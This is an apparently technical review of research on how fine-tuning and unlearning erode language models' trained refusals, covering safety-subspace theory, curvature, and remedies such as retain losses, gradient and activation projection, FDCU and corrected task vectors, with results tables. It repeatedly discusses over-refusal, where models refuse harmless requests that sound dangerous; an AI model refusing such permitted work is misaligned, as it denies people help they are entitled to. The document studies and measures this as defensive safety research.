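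If u is a random direction of length 1, the squares of its n components add up to 1, and by symmetry each square averages 1/n. The squares of the d components inside the safety subspace therefore add up to d/n on average.

For a model with 7 billion weights and a safety subspace of 1,000 dimensions (a figure chosen only for illustration), d/n is about one seven-millionth. If the model is equally sensitive in all 1,000 directions, a random update does that fraction of the damage of an equally long update inside the subspace, and it would have to be about 2,600 times longer to do as much.

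Real fine-tuning does far more damage than this. Springer and colleagues trained two small models on several datasets and had a judge model score their replies to harmful requests from 1 (harmless) to 5:

| Training data | Qwen3-1.7B, LoRA | Qwen3-1.7B, all weights | Llama 3.2 3B, LoRA | Llama 3.2 3B, all weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
| 100 maths problems | 3.63 | 3.42 | 1.10 | 1.38 |
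| Dialogue summaries | 2.07 | 2.15 | 1.10 | 1.77 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.92 | 3.86 | 2.46 | 3.65 |
| Harmful answers | 4.55 | 3.98 | 4.89 | 4.51 |

Training Qwen on a hundred maths problems damaged its safety training almost as much as training it on bad medical advice. The simplest explanation is that training updates, which aren't random, may point into the safety subspace from the start. Springer and colleagues focus more on the case where the first update avoids the subspace and later ones enter it.

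### How curvature bends the path

Let g be the gradient of the fine-tuning loss at the start and H its matrix of second derivatives. If the steps are very small, the weights after a short time t have moved by about

−t g + (t²/2) H g

The first term describes movement in a straight line, and the second describes how the path bends because the gradient changes as the weights move. Even if g has no component in the safety subspace, H g may have one.

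Take a model with two weights, x and y, both starting at 0. The fine-tuning loss is −x + 0.5xy, and the safety loss is y². The starting gradient is (−1, 0), so the first step changes only x and looks perfectly safe. But the gradient's second component is 0.5x, which grows as x grows and pushes y below zero:

| Time | x | y | Safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.51 | −0.06 | 0.004 |
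| 1 | 1.04 | −0.26 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 2.35 | −1.09 | 1.18 |

Each doubling of the time multiplies the safety loss by about 17. This is close to the expected factor of 2⁴ = 16, since y at first grows as t² and the loss therefore grows as t⁴. Removing the safety component from the first gradient would not help, because that component is already zero.

The general theorem has three main assumptions, which Springer and colleagues together call the Alignment Instability Condition:

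- The large values of F lie in a small number of directions.
- The starting gradient has a component of at most ε in the safety subspace.
- The bend H g has a component in that subspace of size at least γ, after weighting by F.

The proof also assumes a smooth gradient, plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps, and a model that starts at the optimum for safety or meets a weaker version of that condition. The weighted movement into the subspace is then at least (γ/2)t² minus a term proportional to εt and a remainder that grows as t³. Squaring the leading term gives damage that grows as t⁴, which Springer and colleagues conclude is inevitable.

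That conclusion is too strong. The theorem assumes that the path bends into the safety subspace, so it cannot show that this happens in practice. The fourth-power law also has a gap, because the formula ½uᵀFu has an error of up to a constant times the cube of the distance moved, and this error grows with t³. At t = 0.1, t³ is 0.001 and t⁴ is 0.0001, so the error can outweigh the predicted damage at the short times to which the theorem applies. The two-weight example has no such error because its safety loss is exactly y².

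The experiments support parts of the argument. F had a few large eigenvalues and many small ones, as the theory requires. However, Springer and colleagues estimated F from 100 safe replies, and a matrix built from 100 gradients has at most 100 non-zero eigenvalues, so some of this concentration was guaranteed.

They also calculated uᵀFu, which they call the overlap score, for the updates from training. When they trained all the weights, bad medical advice and risky financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and harmless tasks scored much lower. The score for one set of ordinary instructions, chosen because training on it breaks safety, did not stand out. With LoRA, the scores showed no clear pattern.

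The score depends only on where training ended, so it can't show whether the path bent into the subspace or pointed there from the start. Springer and colleagues did not measure H g because the calculation required too much compute. In the harmfulness table, LoRA training on maths or summaries left Llama as safe as before, which is further evidence that damage isn't inevitable.

### The case against a separate safety subspace

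Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, argue that no set of directions contains safety and little else. For five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the leading directions of the alignment update, which is the difference between chat and base weights that AsFT also uses. They then fine-tuned each chat model separately on maths problems and on harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

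If the directions were specific to safety, they should have captured more of the harmful update than of the maths update. They captured the same share of each, measured by squared length, and no more than random directions did. That share had a larger effect on behaviour than an equal share along random directions, but for both kinds of training. These are the results when Ponkshe and colleagues kept half the directions:

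| Part of the update kept | Llama 3.2 1B: maths accuracy | Llama 3.2 1B: harmfulness (1–5) | Llama-2-7B: maths accuracy | Llama-2-7B: harmfulness (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 2.80 | 20% | 1.74 |
| Along alignment directions | 25% | 3.51 | 26% | 2.61 |
| Along random directions | 22% | 3.34 | 25% | 2.15 |
| All | 36% | 4.07 | 30% | 3.41 |

On the smaller model, the alignment directions accounted for 52% of the maths gain and 56% of the rise in harmfulness, compared with 39% and 43% for random directions. This supports the claim that the alignment directions are good directions for learning anything. Results on the larger model support it less well, because the alignment directions' advantage over random ones was greater for the rise in harmfulness (52% against 25%) than for the maths gain (60% against 50%). This suggests that the alignment directions may be partly specific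 to safety.

In another test, Ponkshe and colleagues mixed 20% harmful examples into the maths data and removed the alignment directions from the resulting update. Harmfulness fell, but so did the improvement in maths. They also compared the leading directions of different updates and found more overlap between maths and harmful training than between harmful training and alignment. That comparison is hard to interpret because the alignment update started from the base model, while the maths and harmful runs both started from the same chat model, which could account for some of their overlap.

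The existence of a refusal direction is compatible with this view. Ponkshe and colleagues found heavy overlap between the main directions in which activations vary on harmful prompts and on maths prompts. But two groups of points can vary in the same thousands of directions and still have different averages along one of them. That direction would be enough to tell the groups apart, yet a comparison of overall variation could easily miss it. Ponkshe and colleagues accept that such a direction can control refusal in a given model, but they doubt that it accounts for all safety behaviour or stays the same when the weights change.

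The studies also disagree less than they appear to, because they define the safety subspace differently. Yang and colleagues (AsFT) and Ponkshe and colleagues both use the direction in which alignment moved the weights, and both find that harmful training has no special overlap with it. Yang and colleagues infer that harm lies outside that direction, while Ponkshe and colleagues infer that the direction isn't specific to safety. Springer and colleagues instead use the directions in which changing the weights affects safe behaviour most. Alignment may not have moved the weights along these directions, so Ponkshe and colleagues' results don't rule out a safety subspace defined this way.

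### What must hold for unlearning

All four weight-space studies used ordinary fine-tuning. The work on activations used models whose weights no one had changed by unlearning. For the results to carry over, several further conditions would have to hold:

- The refusal direction has to keep its meaning after the update. A method that scrambles activations, such as RMU, could make a measurement along the old direction useless.
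- The weights have to stay close to where they started, since the basin and the curvature formula describe only the region around the original model. A GA run that ends in collapse has probably left that region.
- The unlearning loss has to bend the path into the safety subspace. Nobody in these studies measured this, and the AdamW optimizer would follow a different path from the one in the theorem.

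### What each account predicts

If these conditions hold, the three accounts make different predictions:

| Account | GA | NPO | Subtracting a task vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow basin | Leaves the basin soon, because the push does not fade | Stays inside longer, but does similar damage once it has moved as far in the same direction | Safe up to a certain scale, which depends on the vector's direction |
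| Curved path | Little damage at first, then a rapid rise | The same pattern, but slower | Damage grows with the square of the scale, because the subtraction follows a straight line |
| No separate subspace | Forgetting and damage to safety are hard to separate | The same trade-off, reached more slowly | Trimming the vector to protect safety also weakens forgetting |

None of the accounts gives NPO special protection for refusals.

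Sweeney's experiment with random secrets is the best evidence that some separation between secrets and refusals is possible. Subtracting a task vector removed most of the secrets and kept the refusals, which could not have happened if the two had been fully entangled. But he chose edits that passed a check on refusals, so the result shows that a direction with this effect existed, but not that subtraction usually has this effect.

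Mushtaq and colleagues removed refusals with hardly any change in MMLU, but this is weaker evidence against entanglement than it seems. Ponkshe and colleagues checked two of their own models and also found that MMLU scores stayed stable while harmfulness changed. They claim that learning maths and learning harmful behaviour use the same directions, which doesn't imply that losing safety must lower a general knowledge score.

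The curvature account also predicts a difference between GA and task vectors that these studies didn't test. GA reverses the sign of the loss, so g and H both change sign, but their product H g does not. GA therefore moves in the opposite direction from ordinary training but bends to the same side. Subtracting a task vector reverses the whole movement, including the bend.

In the two-weight example, running GA to time 1 moves the model to (−1.04, −0.26), and subtracting the task vector produced by ordinary training over the same time moves it to (−1.04, 0.26). Both raise the safety loss y² by 0.07. But if safety training had stopped short of the minimum, so that the loss was y² + 0.5y, GA would lower it by 0.06 and subtraction would raise it by 0.19. Two methods that produce equal forgetting could therefore change refusals in opposite directions.

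## Regularizers that limit the damage

To forget one thing and keep refusing harmful requests, a developer has to add something to the forgetting loss. Often this is a second loss that rises when behaviour worth keeping changes:

L = L_forget + λ · L_protect

A larger λ gives more weight to protection. Other remedies apply the forgetting loss to fewer words or alter the gradient before the optimizer uses it. Nearly all of them need a sample of the behaviour they are meant to preserve, and how well they work depends heavily on what that sample contains.

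### The retain loss and the KL penalty

The retain loss is the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set:

L_RT = −average over the retain set of log π_θ(y|x)

The KL penalty instead compares the current model's predictions with the reference model's:

L_KL = average over the retain set of D(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they move apart. It is the average of the logarithm of the ratio of current to original probability for each outcome, weighted by the current probabilities.

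Suppose the reference model refuses a harmful prompt with probability 0.9, and unlearning has cut this to 0.6. The KL divergence is 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.1) ≈ 0.31, and the retain loss on the refusal has risen from 0.11 to 0.51. Minimizing either one raises the refusal probability. The KL penalty stops pushing at 0.9, so it preserves the reference model's balance between refusing and answering, including its faults. The retain loss keeps pushing towards 1, so it can train the model to refuse more often than the reference model did.

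At the start of unlearning, the model being trained and the reference model are identical, so the KL penalty and its gradient are zero. After a small weight change u, the penalty is about ½uᵀFu, where F is the Fisher matrix for the retain prompts. It therefore penalizes only weight changes that alter predictions on those prompts. It also requires an extra pass through the reference model for each retain batch, unless the developer stores that model's predictions beforehand.

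### How much weight to give the retain loss

Zhang and colleagues used NPO to train Llama-2-7B-chat to forget 10% of the fictitious authors in TOFU, and varied the weight on the retain loss from 0 to 5. General utility rose steadily with the weight. Forgetting improved up to a weight of 2 but was worse at 5.

A small retain weight need not lower the forgetting score, because the score here measures similarity to a retrained model, which writes fluent answers with the wrong details. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain loss preserves the usual sentence patterns while NPO removes the facts. At higher retain weights, the NPO term probably becomes too weak. AdamW largely ignores the overall scale of the loss, so increasing the weight on one term reduces the influence of the other. If both gradients were the same size, NPO would supply a third of the total at a retain weight of 2 and a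 sixth at a weight of 5.

The best weight also depends on the size of the forget set. Zhang and colleagues used a weight of 5 to forget half of TOFU and 12 to forget 90% of it, and both runs passed the forgetting test with utility above 0.55. They didn't test harmful prompts, so we can't tell from the sweep which weight would preserve refusals.

### What retain data leaves exposed

Both terms average over the retain set, so they protect other prompts only if the model processes them much like the prompts in that set. A refusal of a harmful request differs in both subject and opening words from an answer about a novelist, so a retain set of trivia or general text should do little to preserve refusals. The model's responses to harmless prompts that contain alarming words are equally unprotected.

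The earlier results fit this. A KL term on TruthfulQA did not stop GA from causing over-refusal in MUBENCH, and general safety prompts in Sweeney's retain loss did not preserve the refusals tied to the secrets. Mushtaq and colleagues added refusals to the retain set, but this restored only some of the lost ones. Repairing knowledge holes in this way left new holes elsewhere.

A retain set meant to protect safety training therefore needs refusals of harmful requests on many topics. It also needs helpful answers to harmless requests that sound dangerous, so that the model doesn't learn to refuse everything. DOOR trains directly on refusals and also includes ordinary instructions.

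### Forgetting only some of the words

Most words in a forget-set answer are ordinary ones that the model needs elsewhere. Two methods from 2025 apply the forgetting loss only to the words that carry the unwanted content.

Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, choose the words with two assistant models. One has trained on all the data and the other usually only on the retain set. If p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they give a token, the method selects it when

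|p₁ − p₂| > γ

Both assistants can predict the words "the author's name is", but only the one trained on the forget set can predict the name itself. If they give the name probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, the gap of 0.93 exceeds 0.9, the threshold that worked best on TOFU. The method then runs GA on the selected tokens and up to two tokens on either side, while training normally on the retain set. The assistants can be simple n-gram models, which predict each word from the few before it and take up about 20 megabytes.

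Since the method includes a retain loss, the fair comparison is with GA plus a retain loss:

| Score | Original | GA | GA with retain loss | Selected tokens (n-gram) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU: retained authors | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.39 | 0.44 |
| News: retained knowledge | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| MMLU after unlearning news | not reported | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.26 |

Selecting tokens helped only slightly. The model's MMLU score of 0.26 is about what guessing would give on four-option questions, so it had still lost most of its general knowledge. It also still produced broken text on forgotten questions, writing a string of capital S's or repeating the word "said".

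*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (Zhou, Zytko and colleagues, 2025) identifies unwanted words using either ChatGPT or DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks. With DistilBERT, a hidden word counts as general if the model can predict it from its context, and as unwanted if it can't.

They found that applying unlearning only to the unwanted words isn't enough to preserve utility. On the 5% TOFU task, NPO without a retain loss lowered the utility score from 0.76 to 0.11. Restricting NPO to the unwanted words still reduced utility by 74%. General words also became less likely, although the loss didn't target them, because they depend on the same weights as the unwanted words. Adding a prediction loss on the general words kept them likely and slowed the fall in utility.

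Zhou, Zytko and colleagues then replaced NPO with a loss on the unwanted tokens' logits z:

L_LPL = −(2/β) · average of log σ(β · average over unwanted tokens of (z_ref − z_θ))

NPO can lower a token's probability by raising other tokens' logits, whereas this loss falls only when the token's own logit falls. However, lowering every logit by the same amount leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so a model could reduce this loss without forgetting anything.

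In practice, the model did forget on the 10% TOFU task, where the full method kept about 70% utility and had the best forgetting score of the methods tested. Forgetting news articles was harder. Without a retain loss, the score for retained knowledge fell to zero, as it did under NPO. With a retain loss, that score was 43.7, slightly above NPO's 42.4, but the score for knowledge to be forgotten fell only from 63.7 to 54.7. NPO reduced the latter score to 45.0, and a retrained model scored 31.7.

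Neither study tested refusals, but the likely effect of selection depends on the forget set. If the set contains harmful answers, selection would spare openings such as "Sure, here is" and lower the probability of only the dangerous details. Refusals become more likely when those openings become less likely, so sparing them should make over-refusal milder, but the model would also still tend to start answering harmful requests. If the set contains refusals, selection helps little, because the developer wants to remove the stock phrases themselves.

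### Projecting out the safety gradient

A loss term can only outweigh a harmful update. Projection removes the harmful part before the update happens. Let u be the forgetting update and g the gradient of the safety loss, so that the interference is g · u. Subtracting a multiple c of g from u changes the interference to g · u − c(g · g), which is zero when c = (g · u)/(g · g). The projected update is therefore

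u′ = u − [(g · u)/(g · g)] g

In the two-weight example from the start, g = (3, 4) and u = (0.1, 0), and the update raised the safety loss by 0.3. Here c = 0.3/25 = 0.012, so u′ = (0.1, 0) − (0.036, 0.048) = (0.064, −0.048). The safety loss now changes by 3 × 0.064 − 4 × 0.048 = 0.

Some forgetting goes with the part removed. If u is a plain gradient step on the forgetting loss and s is the cosine between u and g, the projected step makes 1 − s² of the original progress. These are the results for four updates of length 0.1:

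| Overlap with g (s) | Update u | Projected update | Progress kept | Step length for the original progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.08, −0.06) | (0.08, −0.06) | 100% | 0.10 |
| 0.6 | (0.1, 0) | (0.064, −0.048) | 64% | 0.125 |
| 0.96 | (0.08, 0.06) | (0.0224, −0.0168) | 8% | 0.36 |
| 1 | (0.06, 0.08) | (0, 0) | 0% | impossible |

At an overlap of 0.96, a developer has to move 3.6 times as far to get the same forgetting. Damage from curvature grows with the square of the distance, so it could be about 13 times as large. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proved in *Geometric-disentanglement Unlearning* that no other update of the same length forgets faster without first-order harm to the retained data, so choosing a different direction can't avoid the loss of progress. Unlearning refusals on one topic while protecting refusals on others probably belongs near the bottom of the table.

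Protecting refusals also isn't enough to prevent over-refusal. That requires a second projection, against the gradient of the loss on helpful answers to harmless prompts. In the earlier example, that gradient was (−2, 1). Together with (3, 4) it spans the whole plane, so with only two weights, no update would remain. A real model has billions of weights, which leaves many more directions for the update, but each additional protected behaviour removes part of it.

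### When the safety gradient is close to zero

If safety training has reached a minimum, g is zero and there is nothing to project out. Even when g is useful, *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) shows that a curvature term like the one Sweeney derived for gradient ascent remains after projection.

Using the gradients of individual examples helps with both problems. Suppose two refusals have gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 0). Their average is zero, so projecting against it does nothing, and the update (0.1, 0.1) still raises the loss on one refusal by 0.1. Projecting against each gradient separately leaves (0, 0.1), which affects neither refusal. The Fisher matrix F estimated from these refusals is the average of each gradient times its transpose, so an update u that is orthogonal to every gradient also has uᵀFu = 0. Such an update avoids the curvature that F captures,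 but only for the sampled refusals.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues project the forgetting update against the individual gradients of a small batch of retain examples, then add the usual retain step. Combined with SimNPO, the method improved forgetting by up to 62% and retention by up to 31%, as measured by extraction strength. Accuracy on WMDP's hazardous cybersecurity questions fell by only a further 0.36%, without lowering MMLU scores. They didn't test refusals, and protecting those would require adding refusal examples to the retain batch.

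Another option is to make refusals less sensitive to weight changes before unlearning starts. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control*, Yang, Tao and colleagues (2026) perturb the weights that matter most for safety while doing safety training, so that training settles where the loss is flatter. They measured that fewer than 0.5% of neurons accounted for over 80% of the worst-case rise in the safety loss. They estimate that the distance the weights can move before the model becomes unsafe is inversely proportional to the square root of the sharpest curvature, so cutting that curvature to a quarter doubles the distance. They tested the resulting models on new kinds of prompts and noisy training data, but it is still unknown whether the benefit survives unlearning.

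### Protecting activations instead

A layer with weights W turns an input activation x into Wx. If an update ΔW satisfies ΔWx = 0, the layer's response to that input doesn't change, however large the update. Belieni, Erthal and colleagues (2026) use this in *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* to stop each new unlearning request from disturbing earlier ones. They store the main directions of the activations from past forget sets as the columns of a matrix V and replace each gradient G with G(I − VVᵀ).

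Belieni and colleagues proved that the model's output on a fully covered example stays exactly the same through any number of later unlearning requests. A developer could store activations from refusals in the same way. A harmful prompt produces the same activations whatever reply follows, so this would keep the probabilities of the reply's first token unchanged, and therefore also the choice between refusing and complying. On covered prompts, that should prevent both lost refusals and over-refusal. Belieni and colleagues did not try this, and their guarantee doesn't extend to reworded prompts. It also weakens when they compress the stored activations to save memory.

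Belieni and colleagues identify a practical problem for all projection methods. Adam rescales each weight's step separately, which can turn a harmless direction into a harmful one. Its first step moves every weight by the same amount, so the projected update (0.064, −0.048) might become (0.05, −0.05). The safety loss then changes by 0.15 − 0.20 = −0.05 instead of 0. Here the error strengthens refusals, but with other numbers it could weaken them. They therefore require the projection to be applied after the optimizer has computed its step, and they freeze the parameters the projection doesn't cover.

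Protecting activations can also prevent forgetting. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) points out that if the forget set's activations lie entirely inside the protected space, no permitted update can change the layer's response to them. Its method protects only directions above a chosen threshold, so raising the threshold allows more forgetting but weakens the protection.

### Projection in safety training

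*Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest test of projection on safety, but it reverses the roles by changing the model's safety behaviour and protecting its general ability. The method computes one gradient on about 200 examples of helpful answers and another on about 200 examples of truthful ones, and removes both directions from every safety update.

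The table shows results after DPO on safety data. StrongREJECT measures resistance to harmful requests, IFEval measures instruction following, and SimpleQA measures accuracy on hard factual questions. Higher is better on all three.

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B: StrongREJECT | Llama: IFEval | Llama: SimpleQA | Qwen 2.5 7B: StrongREJECT | Qwen: IFEval | Qwen: SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 67.3 | 1.9 | 44.8 | 64.3 | 3.3 |
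| DPO | 97.7 | 41.2 | 0.3 | 63.6 | 63.2 | 1.6 |
| DPO with 10,000 general examples | 57.3 | 64.5 | 2.6 | 46.9 | 62.9 | 3.3 |
| DPO with projection | 85.9 | 63.8 | 3.1 | 72.6 | 63.4 | 3.4 |

Mixing in general data preserved general ability but nearly cancelled the safety training. Projection preserved most of the general ability and most of the effect of the safety training. On Llama, projection still worsened safety by 12 points on StrongREJECT, as expected when the two gradients overlap. On Qwen, safety also improved, which doesn't follow from the first-order argument.

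Each protected direction preserved little outside its own subject. Qwen's SimpleQA score was 1.9 with only the helpfulness gradient and 3.2 with only the truthfulness gradient. The directions also go out of date as the weights change. Recomputing them every 5 steps gave the SimpleQA score of 3.4 in the table, while never recomputing them gave 1.5, no better than plain DPO. In a separate comparison using supervised fine-tuning, projection increased training time from 1 hour 49 minutes to 2 hours 56 minutes, while training with general data mixed in took 4 hours 5 minutes.

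In unlearning, the protected gradient would instead come from refusals. Safety training may already have brought the loss on these close to a minimum, so individual gradients would matter more than their average. GA can also move the weights much further than DPO does, which makes the protected directions go out of date sooner. But refusals use a small stock of phrases, so a few directions might cover them better than two directions cover all of general ability. That would help when the forget set consists of neutral facts, but make matters worse when it consists of refusals.

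Sun and colleagues used XSTest as a safety score in which higher is better. Qwen's score rose from 65.5 to 87.0 after plain supervised safety training. Training on refusals is unlikely to reduce over-refusal that much, so the score probably also rises when the model refuses the unsafe prompts.

### Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment*, argue that unlearning often hides knowledge by building up weights that suppress it, and that later fine-tuning easily undoes the suppression. Their method, FDCU, limits the weight change Δθ in two ways:

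ΔθᵀFΔθ ≤ ε₁ and ΔθᵀHΔθ ≤ ε₂

F is the Fisher matrix for harmless retain data, so ε₁ limits movement in the weights that ordinary answers depend on. The AsFT penalty instead restrains all movement outside one direction. The mask H (not a matrix of second derivatives here) marks weights that don't help produce the harmful answer. To find them, FDCU multiplies each weight by the derivative of the answer's log-probability with respect to that weight. The product A estimates how much the log-probability would fall if the weight were set to zero, and H marks every weight with A ≤ 0.

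A weight of 2 with a derivative of 0.3 has A = 0.6. GA moves it against the derivative, towards zero, which weakens a weight that was helping to produce the answer. A weight of −1 with a derivative of 0.5 has A = −0.5. GA makes it more negative, strengthening a weight that was already suppressing the answer. The limit ε₂ restricts changes of this kind.

An exact solution would require inverting a matrix with a row for every weight. FDCU instead treats weights separately and multiplies each one's gradient by

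1/(1 + αf) · 1/(1 + βh)

where f is the weight's scaled Fisher value and h is 1 for marked weights and 0 for others. With the chosen values, α = 50 and β = 20, a marked weight still moves at 1/21 of its usual rate, so the block is not as strict as the paper's wording suggests. Under Adam even that could disappear, because its rescaling would largely cancel a constant mask unless the developer applies the mask to the finished step.

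To test safety, Li, Li and colleagues made models unlearn descriptions of subjects from harmful instructions. They then sent harmful prompts, including jailbreaks, and counted replies containing refusal words. Finally, they retrained the models on part of the forget set and tested them again. The comparison includes CKU, which is GA with the neurons most useful for general knowledge frozen, and CIR, which removes common components from activations and gradients before each update. These are the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct:

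| Method | Refused | Refused after retraining | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79.6% | 70.7% | 66.6% | 10.3 |
| GA | 86.9% | 78.6% | 63.4% | 17.8 |
| CKU | 93.5% | 80.3% | 65.7% | 14.7 |
| CIR | 93.0% | 91.5% | 65.5% | 10.9 |
| FDCU | 93.9% | 91.7% | 65.8% | 10.7 |

FDCU clearly beats GA but performs almost the same as CIR. The refusal rates for FDCU and CIR differ by less than a percentage point on all three models in the study, and the CIR version of Qwen 2.5 3B refused slightly more often after retraining (89.5% against 88.6% for FDCU).

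The two limits have different effects. On Qwen 2.5 3B, removing the limit on suppressing weights barely changed the refusal rate at first, but after retraining the rate was 81.2%, compared with 88.6% when the limit was kept. Removing the Fisher limit lowered the MMLU score from 58.3% to 55.7% and the refusal rate from 91.0% to 84.7%. The refusal rate may have fallen because general damage makes the model less likely to give any clear reply, including a refusal.

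The main gap in the evidence for FDCU is that Li, Li and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. A model that refuses everything would score well on a count of refusal words. Muddled text can also count as a refusal; for example, in a response the paper presents as a successful refusal, the model asks whether the user is willing to continue writing AI responses. The mask may limit over-refusal, because weights that drive refusals probably also suppress harmful answers, so it should stop GA from strengthening them too much. Running XSTest would show whether the mask does limit over-refusal.

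### Correcting a task vector

Subtracting a task vector involves no forgetting loss to regularize, but Sweeney found another way to protect refusals. In his experiments, the model was trained on the secrets before it was trained for safety. The safety training changed the effect of the earlier update, so the original task vector no longer exactly matches what training on the secrets added.

Suppose learning the secrets moved the weights by Δ = (1, 0), and safety training turned this difference into (1, 0.3). Subtracting Δ leaves an error of (0, 0.3), and no choice of scale can remove it. To estimate the missing part, Sweeney runs the same safety training again from weights moved the opposite way. If θ_A stands for the weights before the secrets and T(θ) for the result of safety training from θ, the correction is

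R = ½[T(θ_A + Δ) − T(θ_A − Δ)] − Δ

He then subtracts λΔ + γR from the final model, choosing λ and γ on validation data.

On three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters, the corrected edit raised refusal closure (0 for no change, 1 for matching a model never taught the secrets) by 0.33 to 0.44 over plain subtraction. On a 9-billion-parameter model, the gain was 0.28. The corrected edit scored higher than plain subtraction in every trial and hid the secrets about as well. Dropping some of the vector's entries instead was less effective.

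The method requires an extra round of safety training and the weights from before and after the model learned the secrets, so in practice only the original developer could use it. It could also favour an edit that makes the model refuse too much. Among edits that pass checks on secrecy, skills and refusals, it selects the one with the largest refusal margin, and none of the checks uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous.

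### Which remedies anyone has tested on refusals

All of these studies measured general ability, retained knowledge or a specific skill. Far fewer measured both kinds of damage to refusals:

| Remedy | Study | Refusals of harmful prompts | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retain-loss weight | Zhang and colleagues | No | No |
| Refusals in the retain set | Mushtaq and colleagues | Yes | Yes |
| Token selection | Wan and colleagues | No | No |
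| Token selection with a logit loss | Zhou, Zytko and colleagues | No | No |
| Gradient projection | Zhou, Zhang and colleagues | No | No |
| Activation projection | Belieni and colleagues | No | No |
| Projection in safety training | Sun and colleagues | Yes | Unclear |
| FDCU | Li, Li and colleagues | Yes | No |
| Corrected task vector | Sweeney | Yes, by refusal margin | No |

*DualOptim+* (2026) changes how the optimizer handles the forget and retain gradients. It reports the best balance between safety and general ability of the methods it compared, and less exaggerated caution on XSTest. But its safety experiment trained a model on 2,000 safety instructions mixed with 20,000 ordinary ones. That teaches new refusals and doesn't test whether existing ones survive when a model unlearns something else.

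The projection methods have the strongest theory, but in their unlearning experiments they were used to protect facts and general text. Their guarantees would apply to refusals and to harmless prompts that sound dangerous only if someone included them in the protected set. Checking the result with XSTest would take little effort by comparison.
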